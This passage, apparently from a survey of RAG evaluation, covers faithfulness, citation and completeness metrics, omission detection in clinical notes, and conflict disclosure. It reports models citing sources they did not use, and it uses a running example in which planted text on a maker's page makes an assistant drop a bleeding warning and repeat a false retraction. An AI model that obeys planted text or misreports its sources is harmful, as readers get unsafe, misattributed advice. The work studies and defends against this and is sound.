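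Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and shifts the text after it, which could change the answer by itself. Jain and Vedam acknowledge this and describe their results as sensitivity to the input rather than strict proof of causation. The replacement condition partly addresses the problem, because it keeps the number of passages at five and still lowered accuracy by about as much as deletion did. However, a replacement passage can itself mislead the model.

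The study's main measure, correctness, can miss a passage's influence on the answer. In one case the model gave a manga illustrator's birth year as 1970, and after a replacement it gave 1968. The right year was 1962, so correctness didn't change even though the passage had clearly influenced the answer. A test of causal faithfulness should compare the claims in the two answers.

Duplication left Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA unchanged but slightly altered which passages the model listed as used. Such lists are therefore weak evidence of what the model used.

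### When two sources support the same claim

In the supplement answer, both the small trial and the news report support the claim about sleep. If either source is deleted, the model can still take the claim from the other. Testing the sources one at a time therefore makes both look unused, even if the model copied from one of them.

Jain and Vedam tested 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. For 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made it fail.

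In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could still answer questions about long documents when the evidence was covered. Such documents often repeat facts, as when a report gives the same figure in a chart, the text and the summary. The researchers first covered only the location that a benchmark listed as the evidence, then every known copy of the fact. Of the 32 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly with nothing covered, it still answered 94% correctly with the listed location covered, and 53% with all known copies covered. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of originally correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was covered but became wrong when all known copies were. Yuan and colleagues chose documents with repeated facts for this experiment. In a more representative sample, the evidence for about a fifth of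 questions appeared in more than one place, and this was much more common in financial reports.

The objection shows that if a claim remains after one source is removed, that is only weak evidence that the claim didn't depend on the source. The objection doesn't apply when the claim disappears, since it must have depended on the source. Researchers have also found ways to improve the test.

One option is to remove the whole group of sources that support the claim. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write down the fact in question, search for other places that state it and verify each one. In three models, 32% to 38% of correct answers stayed correct when the copies it found were covered, compared with 76% to 86% when only the listed location was covered. The search missed nearly half of the pages that held a copy. Yuan and colleagues also point out that removing the group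 can't show which copy the model read. This hardly matters for the claim about sleep, because the news report is about the trial.

Another approach is to test every combination of sources and average the results, as the Shapley value does. This is a rule from game theory for dividing credit among partners. When the trial and the news report are added to an empty prompt one at a time, whichever comes first brings the claim about sleep into the answer and gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each source receives ½, whereas the removal test gave each 0. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists this equal treatment of equal contributors among the rule's defining properties.

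Each combination of pages needs its own run, so five pages require 32 runs and ten require 1,024. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) considers the exact computation feasible only for small numbers of documents. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares it with leaving out one sentence at a time, and concludes that this quicker method is less robust when supporting sentences are duplicated.

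The model's memory is a harder case because nobody can delete it. If the model already knows that most supplements need no prescription, it will still make that claim after every page is removed, which doesn't show that it originally wrote the claim from memory. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Faithfulness-QA* that following a source can be distinguished from merely agreeing with it only when the source contradicts the model's memory.

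Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, therefore changed facts instead of deleting them. They took a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original. When the passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

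The results show that removing the sources can be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the tested value without any passages for 220 claims, so removing the sources would have made all 220 appear to come from memory. But when the passages contained a different value, the model gave the passages' value for 191 of those claims.

Substitution works for a dose or a date but not for a claim like "X improves sleep", which contains no value to swap. The result also depends on how believable the new value is, since a model may be right to reject an absurd date. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept its remembered value for 4.6% of claims, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century.

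### How often models cite sources they did not use

The most quoted figure is that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues measured this in 2024 on one model, Cohere's Command R+, using Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia.

The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had given a citation, typically two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of a different document without removing anything. Then they asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they counted this as a sign of post-rationalisation, because the document contained the words but no information to support them. Among the new answers that still contained the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had previously cited it for something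 else, and 12% when it was a random document.

So 57% is the highest of three rates at which one model was misled by a planted phrase. In later work, *The Deterministic Horizon* applies the figure to current cited RAG systems in general, and Jain and Vedam repeat it without naming the model or the test.

The test shows that Command R+ chose some citations by matching words. That is a fault, but it doesn't establish that the model had written the claim from memory.

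In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that used the same documents without the planted phrase. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead. The model switched its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web text. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the model may simply be obeying the instruction to cite a passage that contains its answer, since the altered passage does contain those words.

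The control was needed to interpret a variant in which the altered passage was one the model already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited the passage every time without the planted phrase, so the high rate does not show that the phrase attracted citations.

| Study | Change to the sources | Counted as unfaithful | Rate |
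|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Phrase from the answer added to another document | Model cites that document for the phrase | 12% to 57% |
| Khan and Bhuyan | The same, to a passage the model had not cited, with a control | The same | 3% to 15% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Value replaced in every passage | Model keeps the old value | 1% to 16% |

The rates in the last row cover six open models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, they rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the trend continues in much larger models, and all the models in the table are old. Abbas and colleagues at first left the old value in the passages' titles, where the model could still read it, and correcting this roughly halved the rates.

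In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for other claims. A reader therefore can't identify claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

The entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tried also failed, separating the two kinds of claim no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true for ordinary pages, but in their experiment the cited passages contained a different value from the answer, which a good checker should have noticed. The checkers were all fairly small, and their weakness probably explains much of the chance-level result.

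### Why suppressed evidence leaves both measures unchanged

An answer can omit contrary evidence without lowering its groundedness score, for two reasons. Like citation recall, groundedness counts only the claims that the answer makes, so leaving out the regulator's warning doesn't lower it. It also scores each claim using only the most supportive passage. The small trial entails that X improves sleep, so that claim scores 1 whatever the larger trial found. The same answer would still score 4/4 if the larger trial and the warning were deleted from the retrieved set. Groundedness therefore can't distinguish an assistant that ignored contrary evidence from one that never received any.

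Some checkers join all the pages into one text instead of taking the best passage. The joined text both supports and contradicts the claim about sleep, so the verdict depends on the judge and the formula no longer determines it. A checker that recorded a separate verdict for every page would find the contradiction, but it would be measuring disagreement between the sources rather than the answer's faithfulness to them.

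An honest answer can even score lower. Suppose the assistant replaces "X improves sleep" with "the evidence on sleep is mixed". No single page supports the new sentence, because it depends on both trials. The best-passage rule therefore counts it as ungrounded, and the score falls to 3/4.

Planted text can also raise the score. Imagine an answer in which three claims come from the five retrieved pages and a fourth, that regulators test supplements less strictly than medicines, comes from the model's training. The fourth claim is true, but none of the pages mentions it, so groundedness is 3/4. The maker then adds its false notice that a journal has retracted the larger trial, and the model repeats the notice as fact in place of the claim about testing. Because the maker's page is among the retrieved pages and supports the new claim, groundedness rises to 4/4. Excluding that page from the checker's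 evidence would prevent this, but someone would first have to identify the page as the problem.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, call this behaviour context compliance. Their example is a page that repeats the myth that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "yes" is faithful to the page but wrong, while a groundedness check would mark down a model that correctly answers "no" from memory. When Chen and colleagues supplied misconceptions as the retrieved text, a standard RAG system answered only 15% of questions correctly. They describe this as a worst case, not as typical of ordinary retrieval.

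An answer also passes the causal test when the model simply obeys a source. Removing the maker's page makes the claim about a retraction disappear, as it should if the model took the claim from that page. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, a model given passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967 reported that year and cited the passages. They rightly count the answer as both false and faithful to its source.

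A removal test also starts with a claim in the answer and traces its source, so it can't start with a warning that was suppressed. Deleting the maker's page might well bring back the warning about bleeding, but the tester would notice only by looking for claims that appear in the new answer as well as those that vanish from the old one.

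## Whether the answer is complete

Completeness is the share of the necessary facts that an answer includes. Unlike groundedness and the citation scores, it falls when the assistant leaves out the regulator's warning about supplement X. Completeness is difficult to measure because someone has to decide which facts are necessary.

### Complete relative to what

A complete answer might include everything relevant in the retrieved pages, everything relevant that exists, or everything this particular user needs to know. An answer can meet one of these standards and still fall far short of another.

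The retrieved pages are the easiest standard because they are a fixed set of texts. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) use such a standard in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*. They consider it practically impossible to settle on a definite set of facts that an answer should contain, so they measure how many of the relevant facts in a chosen set of texts the answer includes. But a poor search makes this standard too lenient. If the search for supplement X had returned only the maker's page, the small trial and the news report, the misleading answer could have scored 100%.

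Software can estimate whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question before the assistant writes anything. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, built a small scorer, RINSE, that does this from the question and the passages. Across six datasets, it ranked a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models that write answers are much worse at detecting missing information. Twelve open models, told to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer, still answered 40% to 99% of such questions.

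RINSE probably wouldn't help with supplement X, though. The three favourable pages aren't enough for a balanced answer, but they appear to answer both halves of the question because the maker states on its page that X is safe with blood thinners.

TREC's RAG track comes closer to judging an answer against all the available information. Its organisers take facts from a pool of relevant documents, so an answer can lose marks for a fact that its own search missed. Kim and colleagues started from the user's need instead and took their must-have statements from experts' answers, so a fact could be on the list even if no retrieved passage contained it.

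An answer about supplement X should be judged mainly by whether it covers what the user needs to know. Someone who asks about blood thinners needs the bleeding warning more than the dose, even if many of the retrieved pages give the dose.

### Who writes the fact list

TREC assessors have scored answers against fact lists since 2003. In the manual version, an assessor reads the relevant documents and writes down up to 20 facts, each narrow enough to judge as present in or absent from an answer. The assessor marks a fact as vital if a good answer must contain it, and as "okay" if it is worthwhile but optional. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) used this method for part of the 2024 track, where these steps took about two and a half hours per question.

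Pradeep and colleagues also automated the process in a system called AutoNuggetizer:

1. GPT-4o works through the relevant documents in turns, updating a running list of at most 30 facts of up to 12 words each.
2. GPT-4o labels each fact vital or okay, and software keeps the 20 most important.
3. GPT-4o reads an answer and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.

In a mixed version, assessors corrected the model's draft list, which took them about an hour per question.

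The scores are simple fractions:

recall over all facts = facts fully present in the answer ÷ facts on the list

vital recall = vital facts fully present in the answer ÷ vital facts on the list

A partly present fact counts as absent in both. TREC uses vital recall as its main measure.

A fact list for supplement X might look like this:

| Fact | Vital? | In the misleading answer? |
|---|---|---|
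| A small trial found that X improves sleep | Yes | Yes |
| A larger trial found no benefit | Yes | No |
| A regulator warns of bleeding with blood thinners | Yes | No |
| The usual dose | No | Yes |
| Side effects in the small trial were mild | No | Yes |
| X needs no prescription | No | Yes |

The answer contains four of the six facts, so its recall over all facts is 4/6, or 67%. It contains one of the three vital facts, so its vital recall is 1/3. The same answer scored 100% on citation recall, citation precision and groundedness.

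Counting optional facts can make a bad answer look better. If the list had eight more minor facts, such as the capsule's colour and the number in a bottle, and the answer included them all, recall over all facts would rise to 12/14, or 86%, while vital recall would stay at 1/3. Vital recall depends on who labels the facts. If the list writer had marked the dose as vital and the larger trial as optional, the answer's vital recall would be 2/3.

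Models label facts as vital more often than people do. On 36 questions from the 2024 track, GPT-4o marked 66% of its facts as vital, while assessors who had edited its lists marked 61%. Over all 301 questions, GPT-4o marked 73%. Applying the label to more facts makes it less useful for distinguishing the few that matter most.

### What the TREC scores show

Even good systems leave out most of what the assessors consider vital. Upadhyay and colleagues report that in the 2025 track, the best of 20 systems graded by hand had a vital recall of 39%, averaged over 22 questions. Part of the reason is that answers were limited to 400 words and the questions were broad. One covered athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment, training and mindset.

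The score also depends on the grader. When GPT-4.1 graded the same system's answers against the same fact lists, vital recall was 48%, higher than when the assessors graded them. A year earlier, GPT-4o had found fewer facts fully present than the assessors did. A developer therefore can't correct a model's completeness scores by a fixed amount.

Upadhyay and colleagues also report a looser measure, on which the same system scored 70%. They divide each question into topics and count a topic as covered if the answer fully contains at least one fact about it. This measure would be dangerous for supplement X because, if "safety" were a topic, the claim that side effects are mild would cover it, and leaving out the bleeding warning would not lower the score.

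As with citation grades, fully automatic scoring is better at comparing systems than at judging single answers. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked systems by average vital recall, the rank correlation between AutoNuggetizer and the assessors was 0.89 for the questions with edited lists. When they ranked systems on one question at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.49, but it rose to 0.66 when people had edited the list and the model only did the grading. If human time is limited, it is probably better spent on editing the list than on grading.

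### Gaps in the list itself

A fact list can also have omissions, and an answer isn't penalized for leaving out a fact that the list lacks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests whether models can review sets of acceptable answers written by other models. Reviewers with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong items six to seven times as often as missing ones. When two items were missing, they found them only 10% to 15% of the time, and they proposed about one unnecessary addition even when the set was complete. A 72-billion-parameter model found more of the missing items but also made about five times as many unnecessary additions. Asking a second model whether the fact list is complete is therefore a weak safeguard.

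Scores can also rise because a system uses the same method as its evaluator. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes systems submitted to TREC that write their own fact lists and filter their own citations. On one track, where the automatic evaluation checks citations in a similar way, filtering raised citation support from 83% to 99%, and every version of the system scored between 97% and 99%. On the RAG track, where people judged the citations, the versions ranged from 59% to 80%, a difference the automatic evaluation had missed. A developer who uses the same model-written fact list to write an answer and to score it runs a similar risk, because the scoring won't catch the omission of a fact that isn't on the list.

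### Three automatic metrics

Dejl and colleagues compared three ways to find missing facts without a prepared list. Each one sorts the relevant facts in the sources into those the answer covers and those it misses, and the score is the fraction covered.

- **Entailment.** A model splits the answer and each source into single statements and discards source statements that don't bear on the question. It then tests pairs of statements. A source statement is covered if something in the answer entails it.
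- **Question answering.** A model writes questions about the content of the texts. It answers each question from every source and from the answer under test, then compares the replies.
- **End to end.** A model receives the question, the sources and the answer in one prompt and lists what the answer covers and what it misses.

The simplest method, end-to-end, did best in a human check of 50 cases. Its output was fully correct in 88% of cases, compared with 66% for question answering and 48% for entailment. Dejl and colleagues think entailment did badly because the model sees each pair of statements without its context. Entailment also needs a lot of computation. With 10 statements in the answer and 60 in the sources, it has to test 4,740 relations.

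The accuracy of the end-to-end method depended much more on which model ran it, and on long documents the method sometimes failed to match a fact with a reworded version in the answer. Question answering was more consistent, and it lets a reviewer see which question the answer failed.

Scores from different metrics aren't comparable. Dejl and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer 500 questions from an online forum, using three web texts for each. Its answers scored 0.83 with the end-to-end method and 0.71 with the question-answering method. They think the second score was lower because the question-answering method breaks the sources into more facts.

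### Completeness when evidence is retrieved, cited or missing

The medical study by Kim and colleagues shows how much completeness depends on the earlier steps. Experts checked whether each answer contained each must-have statement. Kim and colleagues then grouped the statements by what had happened to the supporting evidence, and compared the answers with those that the same model wrote without retrieval:

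| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, no retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Retrieval made the answers more complete only where the model cited the evidence. Where the search didn't find the evidence, Llama left out many facts it had included when answering without retrieval, perhaps because it kept to the retrieved passages. Across all the must-have statements, retrieval lowered completeness by 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 5.3 points for Llama.

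These results are correlational. A model may select a fact to report and then cite a passage for it, so forcing it to cite more passages might not make its answers more complete. The uncited facts were not harder, though, because GPT-4o included them about as often as the cited ones when it answered without retrieval.

An answer can also cite a page without reporting all the needed facts from it. Even where GPT-4o had cited a supporting passage, its answers omitted a third of the needed facts. For example, an assistant could cite the regulator's page for the legal status of supplement X but leave out the bleeding warning. A checker that treats every cited page as fully covered would therefore overstate completeness.

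People agree fairly well about whether an answer contains a fact. The experts' agreement on completeness was 0.74, well above their agreement on factual accuracy. Models do worse at this task.

### Why models overlook missing text

When an answer omits something, a judge model has no sentence to check. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find missing text in a very simple setting. It gave 14 models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, together with a copy that had about a tenth of the lines removed, and told them to list the missing lines.

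The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71% on a measure that counts both missing lines it failed to find and lines it wrongly named as missing. It scored 95% on numbers but only 31% on code. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tried found nearly all the insertions. Removing fewer lines made the task harder, which suggests that models would struggle to find a single missing warning.

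Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others. A missing line leaves no token for the model to attend to. In support of this, putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 36% on average. The models tested are more than a year old, and ordinary software can find a deleted line by comparing two files. An assistant's answer is harder to check. It rewords its sources, so software can't compare the texts line by line, and nobody can mark a gap without already knowing what is missing.

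### Judging clinical notes

The most thorough test of judge models on omissions comes from medicine, where some doctors use AI scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a judge model that reads the transcript and the note can catch these omissions.

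Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools. Fox and the other authors designed one of the two methods that the paper favours. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements on it.

The team first needed notes with a known gap. Notes written by clinicians couldn't serve as the standard, because all 98 that the team audited differed materially from their transcripts. Instead, a model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list. The team used the list to repair the note, then made a second version with one change. This gave 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, the flawed version lacked the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered fact.

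In their basic test, Fox and colleagues checked whether a judge scored a flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw. Ties counted as half, so random guessing would score about 0.5. They tried eight designs, which varied in whether the judge checked only the note's accuracy or also its completeness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

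In practice, a judge has to decide whether to flag a single note without a clean version to compare it with. One design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the clean ones. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. No design could reliably tell the two kinds of note apart while flagging fewer than 10% of the clean ones.

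In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as other errors. This suggests that missing omissions more often than other errors is not a limit of reviewing in general, though the task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### Remedies that failed

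Fox and colleagues found that telling a judge to look for omissions improved detection, but not enough to make the judge usable. The judge was in commercial use, and its prompt stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% of the flawed notes, while false alarms stayed at 12%.

Using scores instead of verdicts and using eight opinions instead of one each improved the paired comparison slightly, but neither made single notes easier to judge. The team also used GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that do better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the data used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new data.

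Reasoning before answering helped a little. In the main tests, the judges answered without reasoning first. When one judge was allowed to reason, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between the two scores didn't close.

### Listing the facts first

Giving the judge a list of facts to check, instead of asking it what the note is missing, did help. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second model removes weak entries and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others. The judge then decides, for each remaining fact, whether the note contains it.

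A simple version of this pipeline scored 0.79 on omissions in held-out pairs, compared with 0.57 for a plain judge. Giving the plain judge a fact list in its prompt, but still asking for one overall score, raised its score only to 0.63. The list therefore accounts for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

Averaging the verdicts on individual facts can hide an omission. A transcript yielded about 38 facts, so a note that lacks one of them still covers 97%. On average, clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, too small a difference for a threshold to separate them well. Fox and colleagues therefore flagged a note whenever it lacked any fact graded critical. With false alarms held at 2.1%, this rule caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the share of facts covered caught 7.6% from the same verdicts.

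The second successful method was one of GEPA's earlier prompts, which had performed poorly until the team gave the model room to reason. It too has the model list the facts and then check each one, all in a single call. On the full set the two methods compare as follows:

| | Pipeline with the critical-fact rule | Single call with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
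| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Both methods still miss most omissions. They almost always fail when the note repeats the omitted fact elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, one method caught none and the other caught four. Missing these cases matters less in a short answer, because the reader will probably see the fact if it remains anywhere in the text.

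The pipeline works much as the benchmark's builders did, so it may be well matched to the test. Fox and colleagues reply that a separate fact-by-fact method, with its own prompts, did equally well in the paired comparison. Fox, a physician, also sided with the pipeline in all ten disagreements examined, without knowing which output came from which system. Because Fox is one of the researchers, this is weaker support than an outside physician's judgment would be. The team also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

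The thresholds didn't carry over to real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of the notes with no known error. The single call flagged 85% of the first group and 44% of the second. Real notes leave out many small facts, so checking them against a strict list reveals something missing in most of them. After the team reset the single call's threshold, it caught 32% with 5% false alarms. The thresholds will probably need to be reset for web answers too, since an assistant's answer is even more selective than a clinical note.

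Fact-by-fact checking is also weak at detecting added or altered content. The pipeline did worse at this than any of the eight simple designs, because a fabricated sentence doesn't remove any fact from the note. A separate groundedness check is still needed.

### Changing the fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions without using a judge. It changes one fact in the source and measures how much less probable the same summary becomes. For example, suppose the share of schools that did well is changed from three quarters to two thirds. A summary that includes the original figure should become less probable, while one that omits it should be little affected.

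Let S be the summary, X the source and X′ the source with the fact changed. A language model gives each token of S a probability, and ℓ(S | X) is the average logarithm of those probabilities when the model has X in its prompt. The effect of the fact is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. This resembles a removal test for causal faithfulness, except that it keeps the summary fixed instead of regenerating it.

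Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without. When averaged over up to three different changes per fact, the measure ranked a summary that omitted the fact as more suspect than one that included it 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that used only the text did so 64% of the time. Deleting an unrelated passage had almost no effect, so the signal came from the chosen fact.

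But much of it came from the fact's wording. Rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning also changed the summary's probability, and the figure fell to between 59% and 62% after the researchers subtracted that effect. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it. The models were small and old, and many commercial services don't provide the token probabilities the method needs.

For supplement X, a tester could reverse the bleeding warning on the regulator's page and see whether the answer became less probable. But the tester would first have to know that the warning was the fact to change. Like the pipeline, COVERAGE-TRACE depends on a list of facts made by someone else.

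### A fact list that planted text cannot steer

None of these experiments used hostile sources. In a clinical transcript, nobody is trying to influence the list of facts. On the web, the maker's page can influence the list as well as the answer. If both leave out the bleeding warning, the check will still count the answer as complete.

This could happen in AutoNuggetizer, which keeps a running list of facts. At each turn, the model receives the current list and some new text, then returns a revised list with only the most important facts. If the regulator's warning were already on the list when the maker's page arrived, planted text on that page could cause the model to drop it. The end-to-end method of Dejl and colleagues, the most accurate of their three metrics on honest sources, is at least as exposed because one prompt holds the maker's page, the regulator's page and the answer.

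The list writer shouldn't see the answer either. A model that has just read a fluent answer about sleep, dose and mild side effects may build its list around those topics. The extraction call in the clinical pipeline never receives the note, so the note can't influence the list.

A safer procedure keeps the pages apart, as RobustRAG does when it answers from each page alone:

1. Before any page is opened, a model divides the user's question into topics, such as whether X improves sleep and whether it is safe with blood thinners. Facts that bear directly on these topics are vital.
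2. A separate model call for each page lists the facts on that page, with the page's name attached.
3. Ordinary software joins the lists and keeps every fact, including those that only one page reports.
4. A judge checks the answer for one fact at a time.

Text on the maker's page can now distort the maker's list, but it can't remove anything from the regulator's list. The third step matters as much as the separation, because a vote there would discard the lone warning again. The question-answering metric already partly works this way, because it generates questions and answers from each source separately.

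The maker can still add facts to the list. Dejl and colleagues warn that their metrics don't account for how reliable a source is, so an answer may lose marks for leaving out misinformation. Suppose the maker's page adds ten flattering claims to the list of six facts. An honest answer that reports the original six and none of the ten scores 6/16, or 38%. The misleading answer, with all ten added, scores 14/16, or 88%. Scoring only the vital facts reduces this distortion, but the maker's false notice that the larger trial was retracted would still count as vital. Listing each missing fact with its source is therefore better than giving a single score. A reviewer can then treat the omission of a retraction notice found only on the maker's page differently from the omission of a regulator's bleeding warning.

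The model that decides what is vital doesn't have to be one that follows instructions. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include in the summary. It ranks the sentences without seeing the AI's summary, and a judge model then checks whether the summary covers the top 100. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. An average of 5.6 per summary were confirmed by at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 when a general language model had chosen the important sentences. An attacker could still try to make a sentence look important to such a model, but couldn't instruct it to ignore another page. The method needs thousands of earlier summaries by experts, which a hospital has and a drug information service might have, but a general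 web assistant doesn't.

The list writer should also work from the search results as they stood before any filtering, preferably with a different converter from the assistant's. If a filter such as SearchInject withheld the regulator's page, or the converter dropped the footnote with the warning, a list made from the text that reached the model would lack the warning too. If the assistant searches in several rounds, planted text may have shaped its later queries, so the list writer needs to run a separate search based only on the user's question.

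## Whether the answer says that its sources disagree

A complete answer can still mislead its reader. Suppose an assistant opens with "X improves sleep" and mentions a larger trial that contradicts this claim several paragraphs later. Checking the answer against a fact list would show that it includes both findings, but the reader might never notice the contradiction. Conflict disclosure, which means saying that the sources disagree and what they disagree about, therefore needs its own check.

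### Why one supporting page is enough to pass

Groundedness scores usually check whether any page supports a claim, so they don't count pages that contradict it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer with six claims, each supported by at least one document. FActScore, an earlier metric of this kind, would give the answer a perfect score, even though other documents in the same set contradict four of the claims.

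In September 2025, they also asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved reliable documents with differing views, then recommended vaccination for everyone without mentioning exceptions such as allergies.

A judge model could read all the documents at once and look for contradictions. Liu and colleagues say this is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long texts.

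### How ConflictScore works

ConflictScore keeps the documents apart. One model call splits the answer into claims. Further calls compare each claim with each document and label the pair as support, contradiction or irrelevant. Software then computes two scores, and lower is better for both:

CS-C = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document ÷ all claims

CS-R = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

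For the misleading answer about supplement X, the labels might look like this:

| Claim | Pages for | Pages against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| X improves sleep | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Side effects are mild | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The usual dose | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X needs no prescription | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four claims are in dispute, so CS-C is 0.50. CS-R is (1/4 + 1/3 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.15. A reviewer can also see from the labels which pages disagree with which claims.

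The result depends on the judge counting the bleeding warning as a contradiction of "side effects are mild". A judge might instead label the warning irrelevant because X can be mild for most people and dangerous with blood thinners. CS-C would then fall to 0.25, and the reviewer would see no sign of the regulator's page.

A document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim. This rule is meant to reward answers that disclose disagreement between sources. If an answer says that X helped in a small trial but not in a larger one, the pages on both sides support part of the claim, so it doesn't count as disputed.

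Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 examples assembled from existing datasets. Each example has one claim and several documents, and the task is to decide whether the documents conflict over the claim. Some conflicts come from passages that researchers had altered, some from different people or places with the same name, and some from real web pages on opposite sides of a question. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the labelling had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.90, for an F1 score (a combination of the two) of 0.94. The F1 scores with two other models were within 0.01 of that.

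The real web pages are closest to the supplement question. On these, Gemini found 94% of the conflicts but raised false alarms for 16% of the claims that had no conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised false alarms for 29%. Only 79 claims had no conflict, so both false-alarm rates are rough. Many of the apparent errors across the benchmark may be correct verdicts. When the researchers inspected 50 of them, 28 came from wrong labels in the original datasets. Another 11 involved documents that contradict themselves, such as an article that first suggests cats can read human emotions and then concludes that they can't.

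ConflictBench tests only this yes-or-no judgement. It doesn't test whether an answer with a lower CS-C or CS-R is a better answer.

### Prompts that ask for balance

Liu and colleagues then used the scores to grade reports by three models. They took 100 disputed questions, gave each model pages from both sides, and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject. The plain prompt didn't mention disagreement. A second version added a brief request to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts, and a third gave detailed rules for hedging and for attributing claims to their sources. Average CS-C hardly moved:

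| Model | Plain prompt | Brief request | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The detailed rules even made Qwen3's score worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules led models to write sentences like "A reports this; B reports that", which the software then split into separate one-sided claims.

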